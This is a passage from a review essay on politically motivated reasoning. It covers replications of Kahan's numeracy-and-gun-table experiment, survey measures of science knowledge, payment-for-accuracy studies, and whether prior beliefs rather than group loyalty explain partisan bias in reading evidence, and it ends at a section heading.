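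Some of the article's confidence intervals do not match their estimates. For instance, the overall estimate for numeracy is 0.111, but its interval runs from 0.035 to 0.077. The size of the benefit from numeracy is therefore unclear from the article, though the estimate and the entire interval are positive.

The interval for the interaction runs from −0.04 to 0.0043. Intervals of this kind are normally symmetrical around the estimate, so the upper limit is probably a misprint for 0.043. With that correction, the interval is about as wide as expected for a sample of this size if the researchers measured numeracy in standard deviations. If they did, the bias could plausibly grow by up to 4 points with each standard deviation of numeracy, or by about 9 points between people one standard deviation below the average and people one above it. The original experiment's estimate for the same comparison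 was about 22 points. The new data are therefore hard to reconcile with growth that large, but they are consistent with growth of a few points.

The evidence on gun control alone is more limited. Dividing the sample among five topics left about 470 people for each, fewer than the roughly 555 who saw a gun table in the original experiment. The interaction for gun control was −0.11, opposite in direction to the original finding but not statistically significant (*p* = 0.089). Accuracy was 19 points higher for congenial results among people with below-median numeracy, but only 2 points higher among those above the median.

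Chance could have produced the difference, so it does not show that numeracy protects people from bias about guns. The story also differed slightly from the original, as it was about gun deaths rather than crime. But the result does not support the idea that bias grows with numeracy on gun control and not on other topics. Only taxation showed a pattern like the original, but it was also not significant (*p* = 0.069). For the other three topics, the *p*-values were all above 0.3.

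Stagnaro and colleagues also checked whether people were giving the answer they already believed. Participants were 6 points more accurate when the result matched their prior belief about the policy's effect. After the researchers allowed for this, participants were still 8 points more accurate when the result suited their political side. Numeracy did not noticeably change either effect.

The general bias has therefore replicated much more consistently than the finding that it grows with numeracy. Researchers have found the bias in several countries and on many topics, though not in the COVID-19 experiment. In the largest sample it was 9 points, much smaller than the original experiment suggested. The evidence that the bias grows with numeracy comes mainly from the original team's two experiments and the small Australian one, plus others that Connor and colleagues count as successes but Stagnaro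 and colleagues do not. The most precise independent test found no increase in the bias with numeracy.

The claim that more skilled reasoners interpret the same data with more political bias is probably wrong for tables like these, or true only to a small degree. In the data from Stagnaro and colleagues' survey, numerate people on both sides read tables with politically unwelcome results better than less numerate people did, but the gap between how well they read welcome and unwelcome results was just as wide as among less numerate people. Better numeracy would give the public a more accurate picture of the evidence without bringing the two sides' readings closer together.

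### Making the numbers easier to read

If skill does not drive the bias, the difficulty of the task might. Yu and Opfer point out that comparing fractions takes more time and effort than comparing whole numbers, which people do every day. Someone who gives up on the fractions may fall back on an existing belief about guns or refugees. In that case, people should show less bias when the data are easier to read.

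Ballarini and Sloman dropped their scatterplot problems from the main analysis because nearly everyone solved them, so political views can have had little effect on the answers. The problem on stop-and-frisk policing was solved by 95% of students, and the one on immigration and violent crime by 91%. These were mostly liberal students at a selective university, though, and the general public might not find scatterplots so easy.

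They also asked half of their students to choose among interpretations of the data before answering. One interpretation compared the ratios correctly, and the others used misleading shortcuts. Highly numerate students' accuracy rose from 43% to 68%, and the gap in their accuracy between congenial and uncongenial results fell from 25 points to 3. These students could evidently recognise the correct method once they saw it, even when it led to an unwelcome answer.

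The other students' gap also narrowed, from 26 points to 11, but their accuracy fell from 28% to 13%. The gap was smaller because they now usually got both kinds of result wrong. Since a smaller gap is not always an improvement, researchers who report a reduction in bias need to report accuracy as well. Some of the numerate students may also have guessed the purpose of the exercise, since 32% of those who saw the interpretations later reported suspicions about the study.

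The disposition to check an answer may matter more than the ability to calculate. Ballarini and Sloman found that accuracy on the political problems had a correlation of 0.52 with scores on the four cognitive reflection questions in their test, and 0.17 with scores on the other five. Almost everyone got three of those five right, which would weaken their correlation with anything. Still, students who habitually checked tempting answers did better on both political and neutral problems, the opposite of what we would expect if they used reflection mainly to defend their side.

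In the American experiment with 1,202 volunteers, using simpler numbers did not remove the bias. In an easy table that Gustafsson and colleagues give as an example, one group has 20 cases of one outcome and 10 of the other, while the second group has 15 of each. Volunteers read the easy tables more accurately, but they still did better when the answer suited their politics.

Kahan's explanation of the bias depends on shortcuts that mislead, but in these tables comparing the two numbers in the top row always led to the correct answer. At least some of the partisan errors must therefore have another source, such as careless answers based on prior belief or a refusal to endorse an unwelcome result.

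Gustafsson and colleagues suspected that even the easy tables were too demanding, because readers had to realise that they needed proportions and then calculate them. They ran two experiments with UK residents, 974 in the first and 1,004 in the second. The political story was about German towns that had relaxed their rules on Muslim prayer rooms. In one version, support for Islamic extremism had risen in 75% of those towns and in 84% of towns with unchanged rules, so the correct answer was that relaxed rules went with less extremism.

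The researchers compared participants who scored unusually high or unusually low on a scale of right-wing authoritarianism, which measures support for strict authority, conservatism and traditional morality. Everyone read the same table twice. In the first experiment, the second reading came with a written explanation of the calculation, including the resulting percentages. In the second experiment, the percentages appeared in the table, next to the original numbers.

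The next table shows how much more accurate people were with congenial than with uncongenial results about prayer rooms. Each figure is the average for the high- and low-scoring groups, calculated from the accuracy rates in the article.

| Help at the second attempt | Gap at first attempt | Gap at second attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Written explanation | 21 points | 11 points |
| Percentages in the table | 26 points | 8 points |

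Gustafsson and colleagues conclude that the explanation reduced the bias only slightly, while the percentages reduced it substantially. The reduction was statistically significant only in the second experiment, but the contrast is less sharp than their wording suggests, because the gap roughly halved with the explanation. In each experiment, only about 170 people from the high- or low-scoring groups were assigned to the prayer room story, so chance could easily account for the difference between a fall of 10 points and one of 18.

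The most striking change was among highly authoritarian participants who saw the uncongenial result, that relaxed rules went with less extremism. Only 31% read it correctly at first, but 62% did once the table included percentages, almost the same as the 64% who read the congenial result correctly. Many had apparently misread the uncongenial result because they had not worked out the proportions, and they accepted it when the percentages were shown.

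Neither experiment included a group that saw the table twice without help, so part of the improvement may have come from seeing it again. The samples were also small enough that large gaps could arise by chance rather than from politics. In the first experiment, highly authoritarian participants were 32 points more accurate about the skin cream when it worked than when it made rashes worse. Gustafsson and colleagues had not predicted this gap, and it did not recur in the second experiment.

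Dieckmann and colleagues (2017), whose work Gustafsson and colleagues describe, also found evidence that clearer presentation helps. Participants read a forecast that a law allowing people to carry concealed guns would reduce sexual assaults by between 500 and 9,000. Supporters of gun rights tended to rate the higher figures as more likely than less supportive participants did. The difference shrank considerably when the researchers added a bell-shaped curve showing that the middle values were the most likely.

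The prayer room experiments also test whether bias grows with numeracy. Highly numerate people were less accurate on the political topic, dropping from 89% correct on the skin cream to 68% on prayer rooms in the first experiment, and from 85% to 75% in the second. Less numerate people did about equally badly on both topics. Kahan and colleagues had seen a similar drop among their most numerate participants. But in the first experiment, Gustafsson and colleagues found no sign that highly numerate people's errors favoured their own side more than less numerate people's errors did. A political topic may just make some highly numerate people less willing to do the arithmetic.

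Scientists and journalists can avoid part of this problem by printing the relevant percentages instead of leaving readers to calculate them. Gustafsson and colleagues accept that this will not help when people reject the source outright. A correct answer also does not show that someone has changed their mind.

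## Whether survey answers show what people know

People who reject a scientific finding in a survey may still know what scientists say about it. Kahan argues in *Climate-Science Communication and the Measurement Problem* (2015) that answers to some questions about science mostly reflect respondents' identities. If so, some of the gaps in earlier surveys are not gaps in knowledge, and teaching people the scientific position may not close them.

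### Evolution with and without a preface

The US National Science Foundation's science literacy test includes the true-or-false statement that human beings "developed from earlier species of animals". In spring 2014, Kahan gave this statement to half of a sample of 2,000 American adults, along with a longer test of scientific knowledge, numeracy and cognitive reflection. If a test question is good, people who do better on the rest of the test are more likely to answer it correctly. Religious and non-religious people with the same overall score did equally well on questions about electrons, nitrogen and mammogram results. On the evolution question, a non-religious person with an average score had about an 80% chance of answering "true", compared with about 30% for a religious person with the same score.

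Religious people with higher scores were no more likely to answer "true". Someone at the 99th percentile of the whole test had about a 79% chance of solving the very difficult mammogram problem. A religious person at that percentile had only about a 23% chance of answering the evolution question correctly, with a margin of error of 13 points.

The other half of the sample saw the same statement beginning with the words "According to the theory of evolution". Of this group, 81% answered "true", compared with 55% for the original wording, and religious people answered much like non-religious people with the same score. Most of those who reject human evolution evidently know what the theory says. A science literacy test that uses the original wording therefore underestimates what religious people know.

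The preface does not show why religious people answer "false" without it. They may believe the theory is mistaken, or they may privately accept it but be unwilling to say so. Kahan describes the answer as an expression of identity, which fits either possibility. He also cites classroom research in which students who learned how natural selection works were no more likely to say they believed in evolution. Students who said they believed in it understood it no better than those who did not.

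### A test of what climate scientists believe

Kahan used the same idea to write nine questions on climate change, most beginning with a phrase such as "Climate scientists believe that". The table shows how many of the 2,000 respondents answered each correctly.

| Statement or question | Correct answer | Answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Global warming will flood many coastal regions | true | 81% |
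| Which gas do most scientists believe raises temperatures? | carbon dioxide | 75% |
| The 2000s were warmer than the 1990s | true | 69% |
| Nuclear power contributes to global warming | false | 52% |
| Warming will have positive as well as negative effects | true | 51% |
| Carbon dioxide from fossil fuels will reduce photosynthesis | false | 32% |
| Warming will increase the risk of skin cancer | false | 31% |
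| Warming has already made hurricanes more frequent and severe | false | 21% |
| Sea levels would rise if the North Pole ice cap melted | false | 14% |

The North Pole question is hard because the ice there already floats and would not displace more water if it melted. For the hurricane question, Kahan relied on a 2013 report in which the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change expressed "low confidence" that human influence had changed hurricane activity.

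People who did better on the general science test also did better on the climate test (a correlation of 0.30), and this was equally true on the political left and right. But people who thought humans were warming the planet scored no higher than those who blamed natural causes or denied that the planet was warming.

Personal belief followed the same pattern as in the 2012 survey. With average general science comprehension, a liberal Democrat had close to an 80% chance of saying that humans are the main cause of warming, and a conservative Republican had less than a 20% chance. At one standard deviation above average, the figures were 90% and 13%. The partisan gap was also widest among people who scored highest on the climate test.

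Kahan concludes that the public has "gotten the memo" about what climate scientists believe. If conservatives and liberals can both report the scientific position, then ignorance of it cannot fully explain their disagreement. Kahan adds that neither side knows much climate science beyond the basics, so a difference in knowledge cannot explain the disagreement either.

### How far the climate test supports that conclusion

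Kahan's own analysis shows the main weakness of the test. Most people did well when the correct answer attributed a danger to climate change and badly when it denied one. For example, large majorities on both the left and right wrongly thought that scientists expect warming to cause skin cancer. Kahan infers that most respondents had a general feeling that climate change is dangerous and assumed that scientists predict whatever harm the question mentioned. Someone who did this could answer the flooding question correctly without having heard what scientists think about flooding.

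However, people who always assumed the worst would not score highly, because they would get the questions on skin cancer, photosynthesis, hurricanes and the North Pole wrong. High scorers had to tell real predictions from invented ones, so their scores are better evidence of knowledge, but few people managed this. The percentages in the table add up to an average score of about 4.3 out of 9, roughly what people would get by guessing at random. The claim that almost everyone knows the scientific position is therefore based on a few easy questions, some of which people can get right by assuming harm.

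The equal scores of left and right also depend on the choice of questions. Left-leaning respondents were somewhat better at recognising real dangers, and right-leaning respondents were somewhat better at rejecting false ones. Kahan included both kinds of question so that neither attitude would have an advantage. That is sensible for separating knowledge from attitude, but a test with more questions about real dangers would have favoured the left, and equal totals do not show that the two sides know the same things.

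More importantly, none of the nine questions asks whether climate scientists agree that humans are the main cause of warming. The flooding question assumes "human-caused global warming" and asks about one of its effects. A respondent could answer "true" while believing that scientists are evenly split over the cause, or that only some of them expect any flooding.

When asked directly, many people underestimate how much scientists agree about climate change. Kahan cites surveys in which a substantial share of Americans denied that there is a scientific consensus on its existence and causes, and an equal share rejected human-caused warming. In an experiment he describes from Perth, Australia, participants who had not been told the true figure estimated on average that 67% of scientists accept that carbon dioxide emissions raise global temperatures. The researchers told the other participants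 that the figure was 97%.

Kahan replies that a question about consensus may measure identity too. A conservative may take it as a request to admit that conservatives are fools, and so deny the consensus. This could explain part of the result, but it is hard to test, because Kahan can count correct answers as knowledge and incorrect ones as expressions of identity. The simplest reading of the evidence is that most Americans on both sides know that scientists link carbon dioxide to warming and warn about its effects, but many do not know how strongly scientists agree. Ignorance of the basic scientific position therefore cannot explain the whole split, though some of it may come from not knowing the level of agreement.

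Kahan's example from south-east Florida shows that people can act on climate science while still disagreeing in what they say they believe about it. Residents of four counties there were as divided over global warming as other Americans, and the most scientifically literate were the most divided. Yet the four county governments, which included both Republicans and Democrats, adopted a joint plan with 110 measures to protect the region and reduce its emissions. In a survey of 1,478 residents, people on both sides overwhelmingly wanted local officials to help reduce the risk from rising seas. Kahan, who advised the project, thinks it succeeded because it asked residents how to protect their region rather than whose side they were on. But people can want a sea wall whatever they think is making the sea rise, so their agreement does not show that conservatives privately accept that humans are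 causing global warming.

### Paying people for correct answers

Political scientists can test more directly whether people mean what they say in surveys by paying a random group for correct answers and comparing its responses with those of a group not paid for accuracy. The money gives people no new information, so if it brings Democrats' and Republicans' answers closer together, some of the original gap did not reflect firm beliefs.

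In Bullock, Gerber and colleagues (2013), *Partisan Bias in Factual Beliefs about Politics*, a simple model shows what payment can and cannot reveal. Suppose a Democrat must choose between an answer that flatters Democrats and one that flatters Republicans. Let *p* be the probability, in this person's own opinion, that the first answer is correct. Let *c* be the pleasure of cheering for the party and *I* the payment for a correct answer, both measured against the value of giving an honest answer, which is set at 1. The Democrat will choose the flattering answer if

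*c ≥ (1 + I)(1 − 2p)*.

If *p* is 0.3, the Democrat thinks the flattering answer is probably wrong. Without payment, the right-hand side is 0.4, so someone whose *c* is 0.6 will cheer for the party. With a payment of *I* = 1, it rises to 0.8, and the same person will answer honestly. But if *p* is 0.5, the right-hand side is 0 whatever the payment. Someone with no idea which answer is correct loses nothing by cheering, so a gap that remains when people are paid may reflect ignorance rather than sincere disagreement. To separate the two, the researchers also paid some people for admitting they did not know.

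Their first experiment, in 2008, used the answers of 419 Democrats and Republicans to questions on topics such as casualties in Iraq and the economy under President Bush. For each correct answer, people in the paid group got another entry in a draw for a $200 gift certificate. The researchers valued each entry at about 17 cents. On the questions that divided the parties, their answers differed by 12% of the length of the answer scale without payment and by 5% with it, a reduction of 55%.

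The second experiment, in 2012, had 795 partisans and paid between 10 cents and $1 for a correct answer. With payment, the gap between the parties' answers fell from about 15% of the scale to 6%. When people could also earn a smaller sum by choosing "don't know", it fell to 3%, 80% less than without payment.

That last reduction reflects people admitting that they did not know, rather than hidden agreement. Given the option, people chose "don't know" for 48% of the questions that had divided the parties. The researchers placed Democrats and Republicans who gave this answer at the same point on the scale, so each such answer automatically narrowed the gap. In the abstract of the version published in 2015, Bullock and colleagues say that Americans know little about politics but often recognise this. The deficit model is right that these people lack the facts, and is wrong about them only if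 it treats their partisan answers as firm misconceptions.

Reminding people to be accurate can reduce partisan differences in survey answers, even without payment. In *You Cannot be Serious*, Prior, Sood and Khanna (2015) asked nationally representative samples of 618 and 1,511 Americans about unemployment, federal debt and other economic facts. They paid some people $1 or $2 for each correct answer. In the larger study, they showed another group a message about how important accurate answers were to the research. Both the payments and the message significantly reduced the difference between the parties.

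Prior and colleagues do not conclude that everyone who changed their answer would otherwise have lied. A Democrat who does not know the unemployment rate may simply assume that it is high because a Republican is president. Being paid to be accurate may lead the same person to think of better evidence. Payment therefore removes careless guesses as well as wrong answers that people knowingly give to favor their party, and these experiments cannot show how much of the reduction comes from each.

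In *Partisan Gaps in Political Information and Information-seeking Behavior*, participants could earn money for accurate answers and look up information before giving them. Partisan cheering had inflated the gap between the parties, but a gap remained even with payment. Records of participants' web browsing also showed a partisan divide. The study attributes the inaccurate beliefs to a sincere preference for evidence that favours one's own side.

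### Paying people to read a table

The same doubt applies to the gun control experiment. A participant who worked out that the table contradicted their side might still have chosen the answer they preferred. Khanna and Sood (2017), in *Motivated Responding in Studies of Factual Learning*, tested this by repeating the task and offering some participants 10 cents for a correct answer. They announced the offer only after the table had disappeared from the screen, so the money could not affect how carefully anyone read the table.

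The first analysis covered 1,290 online volunteers who had passed a short numeracy test. Without payment, supporters of the right to carry concealed guns were 12 percentage points more accurate when the result fitted their views than when it did not, and opponents were 14 points more accurate. Payment did not narrow the gap among supporters, which was 14 points when they were paid. It eliminated the gap among opponents by raising their accuracy on results that contradicted their views from 41% to 57%.

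Khanna and Sood conclude that the supporters misread the table, while many opponents read it correctly but misreported it. The evidence for this contrast is weak. The published standard errors imply that a difference this large between the two sides could arise by chance about 8% of the time. In a later sample of 1,055 people who all saw an uncongenial result, payment again had no effect on supporters' accuracy. It raised opponents' accuracy from 26% to 33%, but that rise is not statistically significant by the usual two-sided test.

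Participants in two of the studies also read a table about raising the minimum wage, which gave percentages instead of raw numbers. Payment reduced the gap among opponents of a higher minimum wage from 27 points to 16. Supporters did better with uncongenial results than with congenial ones, by 11 points without payment and 7 with it. This is probably because the version with a result against raising the minimum wage was easier, since both sides were more accurate on it. Averaging the two sides cancels out the difference in difficulty and leaves a political bias of about 8 points without payment and 5 with it.

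Other results suggest that many wrong answers were not firm beliefs. Participants remembered the numbers about equally well whether or not the result suited them. In the third study, only 10% of those who answered the gun question without payment were both certain and wrong.

Payment may also have shifted some of the bias to participants' ratings of the gun study. They rated how convincing and well done it was, from 0 to 10. Results that fit their views scored 0.08 points higher than results that didn't when participants were unpaid, and 0.42 points higher when they were paid. Khanna and Sood suggest that people who had to admit an unwelcome result responded by rating the study more harshly. The change in the rating gap is small enough to be due to chance.

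Chung, Govindan and Pechenkina (2022), in *The effect of incentives on motivated numeracy amidst COVID-19*, tested whether payment would make people read data more carefully. In May 2021, they showed 3,050 American adults a table of COVID-19 cases in cities with and without mask mandates. Before showing the table, they promised two thirds of the participants $1 for a correct answer. About 42% answered correctly with or without the offer, which is worse than guessing.

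The table shows the main results on how much paying respondents reduces bias. For Bullock and colleagues, the gap is the distance between the parties as a percentage of the answer scale. For the other studies, it is the difference in accuracy between congenial and uncongenial results, in percentage points. The figures for Khanna and Sood give equal weight to the two sides of each issue.

| Study and task | Gap without payment | Gap with payment |
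|---|---|---|
| Bullock and colleagues, first experiment | 12 | 5 |
| Bullock and colleagues, second experiment | 15 | 6 |
| Khanna and Sood, guns | 13 | 5 |
| Khanna and Sood, minimum wage | 8 | 5 |
| Chung and colleagues, less numerate people | 4 | −1 |
| Chung and colleagues, more numerate people | 15 | 9 |

Payment removed more than half of the gap in answers to questions about political facts. In the table-reading experiments, all the estimates suggest that payment reduced bias, but they are much less certain. The estimated reduction is 8 points for guns, with a margin of error of about 11, and 3 to 4 points for the minimum wage, with a margin of about 8. Chung and colleagues expected payment to reduce bias more among numerate people but found no clear evidence that it did. Insincere answers probably account for some of the bias in the table experiments, but nobody has measured the share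 precisely.

In the mask experiment, bias was also greater among the more numerate participants, by 12 points without payment (*p* = 0.07) and 10 points with it (*p* = 0.02). This gives some support to Kahan's original finding that bias grows with numeracy, which Stagnaro and colleagues did not reproduce. But the results depended on the order of the questions. Unpaid participants showed an overall bias only when they took the numeracy test after reading the table. When the test came first, payment made the more numerate participants more biased.

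An unplanned analysis by Chung and colleagues suggests that payment reduced bias among conservatives and increased it among more numerate liberals. In Khanna and Sood's gun experiment, bias instead fell among opponents of concealed guns, who are mostly liberal. Together, the two studies give no reason to think that either side is generally less sincere than the other.

None of these experiments included payment for answers about evolution or the cause of global warming, so they cannot show how much of the division on those topics is insincere. Paid answers on those topics would also be harder to interpret. A religious person who sincerely rejects evolution knows which answer a researcher will mark as correct, and might give it for a dollar without believing it. Like adding the words "According to the theory of evolution" to a question, payment would then reveal what the person knows about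 the scientific position but not whether they accept it.

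## Whether group loyalty or prior belief explains the bias

A person who sincerely misjudges unwelcome evidence may not be defending a group. Someone who already believes that gun bans reduce crime has an ordinary reason to doubt a study that finds the opposite, even if none of their friends care about guns. The difference matters because prior beliefs can change as people learn more, while people who judge evidence by group loyalty may keep resisting it.

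### Judging a test of open-mindedness

Kahan (2013), in *Ideology, motivated reasoning, and cognitive reflection*, reported an experiment in which group loyalty seemed to bias people's judgment, most of all among careful thinkers. In July 2012, 1,750 American adults took a three-question test of cognitive reflection that included the bat-and-ball problem. Another question asked how long 100 machines need to make 100 widgets if 5 machines make 5 widgets in 5 minutes. The answer is 5 minutes, though 100 is tempting. The average score was 0.65 out of 3.

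All participants then read that psychologists believe the test measures how reflective and open-minded someone is. Kahan told one randomly chosen group nothing else. A second group also read that, in a recent study, people who accept evidence of climate change had scored higher than people who reject it. A third group read instead that people who reject the evidence had scored higher. Participants then rated, on a six-point scale, how strongly they agreed that the test is good evidence of open-mindedness. The table shows the average ratings.

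| What participants read about test scores | Left-leaning participants | Right-leaning participants |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about climate change | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| People who accept climate change score higher | 3.5 | 2.4 |
| People who doubt climate change score higher | 2.6 | 3.1 |

People on the left and the right both thought more highly of the test when their own side of the climate dispute had done well on it. The effect was about equally strong in both groups, which counts against the view that conservatives are especially prone to this bias.

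Kahan also compared people who had got two questions right with people who had got none. When participants read that doubters score higher, the gap between left and right in the chance of calling the test valid was 28 percentage points (plus or minus 19) larger among high scorers than among low scorers, who barely differed by party. When participants read that accepters score higher, the gap was only 8 points (plus or minus 11) larger among high scorers, which could be due to chance.

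Kahan's theory predicted a wider gap among high scorers in both groups, so the result only partly supports it. The overall statistical evidence is also weaker than the article suggests. Kahan gives a *p*-value of 0.01 for the improvement when his model allows for test scores, but the published test statistic (12.64 with 6 degrees of freedom) corresponds to 0.049.

He suggests that dense wording may have led low scorers to misunderstand the less familiar message, which was that people who believe in climate change are the closed-minded ones. If this plausible explanation is right, high scorers differed from low scorers partly because they understood what they had read, and the experiment is weaker evidence about whether they were better at defending their side.

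### Why the experiment cannot separate the two explanations

Tappin, Pennycook and Rand (2020), in *Thinking clearly about causal inferences of politically motivated reasoning*, object to the standard design of experiments on this bias. When researchers reverse a result so that it goes against a person's politics, they usually also make it go against what that person already believes about the facts. If people judge the two results differently, either group loyalty or prior belief could be the cause.

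Kahan's experiment can illustrate this with invented numbers. Suppose a woman is 90% sure that people who accept climate change are the more open-minded side, and thinks it 50% likely that the test is valid. A valid test would give the more open-minded side the higher score 90% of the time, and an invalid one would favour each side half the time. If she reads that accepters scored higher, the chance of that result is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82 with a valid test and 0.5 with an invalid one. By Bayes' rule, the correct way to revise a probability after new evidence, she should now think it 0.82 / (0.82 + 0.5) = 62% likely that the test is valid. If she reads that doubters scored higher, the same calculation gives 0.18 / (0.18 + 0.5) = 26%.

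Suppose someone is confident that people who accept climate change are more open-minded than those who don't. Her opinion of a test of open-mindedness will depend heavily on whether she agrees with the result, even if her only motive is to be right. Her confidence in the test would differ by 36 points between the two possible results. Someone only 60% sure that accepters are more open-minded would end up 54% or 46% confident in the test, a gap of 8 points. In surveys, the most reflective and best-informed partisans often hold the firmest opposing views on climate change, so prior belief alone could make them look the most biased.

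Kahan recognises that people may judge evidence by their prior beliefs. In a later article that Glüer-Pagin and Spectre quote, he argues that a person engaged in politically motivated reasoning will seem to do this, but that the connection is "spurious" because her wish to hold beliefs that suit her group has produced both the prior belief and the judgement. If so, a researcher who statistically controls for prior belief also removes some of the influence of group loyalty.

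### Studies that measure prior beliefs

In *Rethinking the Link Between Cognitive Sophistication and Politically Motivated Reasoning* (2021), Tappin and colleagues ran three studies of the usual kind but also asked participants what they already believed about the facts. After allowing for those beliefs, they still found that political identity influenced how people judged evidence. They found no evidence that this influence was stronger in people with greater cognitive ability, whereas the influence of prior beliefs fairly consistently was. The results were similar whether they measured ability by cognitive reflection, verbal and numerical intelligence, scientific reasoning or political knowledge.

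This agrees with the experiment by Stagnaro and colleagues, in which political identity still affected how people read tables after the researchers controlled for prior belief. Identity, or something correlated with it, therefore seems to cause a general bias. The strengthening of that bias with ability, which Kahan used to explain why knowledgeable people disagree most, looks more like an effect of prior belief.

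The people in these comparisons differ in many ways besides ability. Bago, Rand and Pennycook (2023), in *Reasoning about climate change*, instead varied how much people could think. Their two studies had 1,007 and 1,266 American participants, who read three arguments for human-caused climate change and three against, and rated their agreement with each from 0 to 100. Some participants could take as long as they liked. Others had 28 seconds per argument and had to remember a pattern of dots while reading, which left them little capacity for deliberate thought.

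The table shows how much the chance to think changed agreement with arguments *against* human-caused climate change.

| Participants | First study | Second study |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone who accepted human-caused climate change | −8.1 | −8.5 |
| Everyone who rejected it | +13.2 | +10.1 |
| Republicans who accepted it | −6.2 | −5.9 |
| Republicans who rejected it | +14.3 | +13.8 |

Thinking brought people's ratings of the arguments closer to what they already believed about the climate, even when that belief was unusual in their party. Republicans who accepted climate change found less merit in the sceptical arguments when they had time to consider them, whereas they should have found more if thinking helped people defend their party.

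In the regressions, prior belief also mattered more than party. Going from neutral to one end of the prior-belief scale changed the effect of thinking by 16 points in the first study and 14 in the second. The same step on the party scale changed it by about 1 point in each study. The published *p*-values imply margins of error of roughly 7 and 9 points on the party estimates, so party could still have a modest effect.

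The studies have other weaknesses. In the first, participants reported their "prior" beliefs only after reading the arguments, so the arguments may have influenced what they reported, but in the second they reported their beliefs beforehand and the results were similar. The 28-second limit was the average time people in a pretest needed just to read an argument, so some participants may not have finished reading. If so, the comparison is partly between people who knew what the argument was and people who did not.

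Extra thinking made no clear difference to how people rated the arguments *for* human-caused climate change. Bago and colleagues suspected that people had already heard these arguments and made up their minds about them. In a further study of 4,733 people, participants found them more familiar than the arguments against it, and extra thinking tended to strengthen the influence of prior belief more when an argument was less familiar (a correlation of −0.64 across arguments). The researchers see this as indirect evidence that people were not just defending their beliefs, since they would presumably defend those beliefs most against arguments they knew well. That assumption is debatable, because a person may have a ready answer to a familiar argument but need time to think of one for a new argument.

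### Comparing people with an unbiased reasoner

A person can judge an argument harshly and still learn from it. Kunda found in 1987 that women who drank a lot of coffee were more critical than others of research linking heavy coffee drinking in women to a disease. Yet they became considerably more worried about getting the disease. *Bayesian or biased?* (Tappin, Pennycook and Rand, 2020) cites this result as a reason to measure what people believe after seeing evidence as well as what they say about it.

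Researchers asked 501 Americans how likely it was that each of 16 political statements was true. One was that unemployment had fallen to a 17-year low under President Trump, and another was that average wages had risen in President Obama's last four years in office. After each answer, the screen showed "TRUE" or "FALSE", and participants knew that this signal was right two times out of three. Later they rated all the statements again.

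Because the reliability of the signal was known, Bayes' rule gives the answer that an unbiased person should reach. Someone who thinks a statement 60% likely and sees "TRUE" should move to

*(0.6 × 2/3) / (0.6 × 2/3 + 0.4 × 1/3) = 75%*.

A politically biased person would go past that figure when the signal favoured their party, or stop short of it when the signal favoured the other party. If ability strengthens political bias, people with high cognitive reflection scores should show this pattern most clearly.

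People with higher scores responded somewhat more to welcome signals, relative to unwelcome ones, than people with lower scores did (*p* = 0.046). The usual test would count this as support for Kahan, but the difference mostly brought high scorers closer to the unbiased answer, because low scorers had responded too little to welcome signals and too much to unwelcome ones. Overall, people with higher scores gave answers closer to the correct one (the rank correlation between score and distance was −0.20). This correlation did not appear in a control study in which participants saw no signals, so steadier answers among high scorers cannot explain it.

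A second study with 1,004 people gave similar results. This time participants estimated the reliability of the signals themselves, and the researchers used each person's estimate to calculate the unbiased answer. On average, participants changed their minds less than their own estimates required, whichever party the signal favoured.

Using people's own estimates of how reliable the signals are can hide the bias Kahan describes, which enters when people decide how much weight evidence deserves. If a Republican thinks the signals are unreliable because several have been unwelcome, the calculation is based on that opinion, and the resulting belief is classed as unbiased. Tappin and colleagues also asked people whether each signal was accurate, and report that these ratings were most politically divided among high scorers, as in Kahan's experiment. There was little evidence, though, that these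 more reflective people used the signals with more political bias.

A one-word signal is also very different from an argument about the climate, and none of the 16 statements was as politically entrenched as gun control. The researchers accept that ability might still strengthen bias on such issues, but their results show that it doesn't do so in general.

### How people can move apart without a motive

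Two people can see the same evidence and move in opposite directions without either of them reasoning badly, if they trust the source to different degrees.

Suppose two people each think a claim is 50% likely to be true, and both hear one report supporting it. The source may be honest or misleading. An honest source makes such a report with probability 0.9 if the claim is true and 0.1 if it is false. For a misleading source, the probabilities are 0.3 and 0.7, so its reports are more often wrong than right.

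Anna is 90% sure that the source is honest. For her, the probability of hearing this report is

- 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.84 if the claim is true
- 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.7 = 0.16 if the claim is false.

She started at 50%, so Bayes' rule takes her to 0.84 / (0.84 + 0.16) = 84%. Ben thinks there is only a 10% chance that the source is honest. His two probabilities are 0.36 and 0.64, so he moves to 36%. They agreed before the report and are now 48 points apart, although both applied the same rule correctly and neither cared what the answer was.

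Ben becomes less confident in the claim because he thinks the source is more likely to be wrong than right. If he thought a dishonest source would report at random, with probability 0.5 either way, he would move up slightly to 54%, and Anna would move to 86%. The gap would still widen, but both would move towards the claim. A person has to suspect active deception to be persuaded of the opposite, as people do who think climate scientists exaggerate to win grants. With the original numbers, anyone who puts the chance of honesty below one third will move away from the claim.

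*Belief polarization is not always irrational* (2014), by the psychologists Alan Jern, Kai-min Chang and Charles Kemp, sets out the general conditions under which rational people can move in opposite directions after seeing the same evidence. If two people agree on how likely the evidence would be if the claim were true and how likely it would be if the claim were false, they must move in the same direction, wherever they started. They can move in opposite directions when the meaning of the evidence depends on something else that is uncertain, such as whether the source is honest. Experiments in which people diverge therefore do not show irrationality unless the researchers also know what participants believed about such factors.

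The philosopher Thomas Kelly gave a different defence in *Disagreement, Dogmatism, and Belief Polarization* (2008). People tend to examine an unwelcome study more closely than a welcome one, and so find more flaws in it. It is reasonable to give a study less weight after finding real flaws in it. Two people who started with the same pair of studies then have different evidence, because each knows about flaws that the other missed. This argument justifies their response to the flaws they found, but not their uneven scrutiny of the studies. People who know they check only unwelcome studies should suspect that the welcome ones have flaws too.

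People can often predict real political disagreement, which Anna's example leaves out. Before the report arrives, Anna thinks it equally likely to move her to 84% or to 16%. The average is 50%, where she started, so she cannot expect to move in either direction. Yet a student who goes to a very liberal university can often guess which way her opinions will shift. Kevin Dorst argues in *Rational Polarization* (2023) that even predictable divergence can be rational when evidence is ambiguous, meaning that people cannot be sure how they ought to respond to it. Someone who finds a flaw in an argument knows what to think, but someone who looks and finds none may wonder whether they missed one. Looking for flaws in one side's arguments can therefore be informative and still tend to push a person away from that side.

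These arguments show what could happen if people reasoned well, but they don't show that Americans who disagree about the climate did. In the second signal study, people fell well short of Bayes' rule on average, even by their own estimates.

### Where the trust comes from

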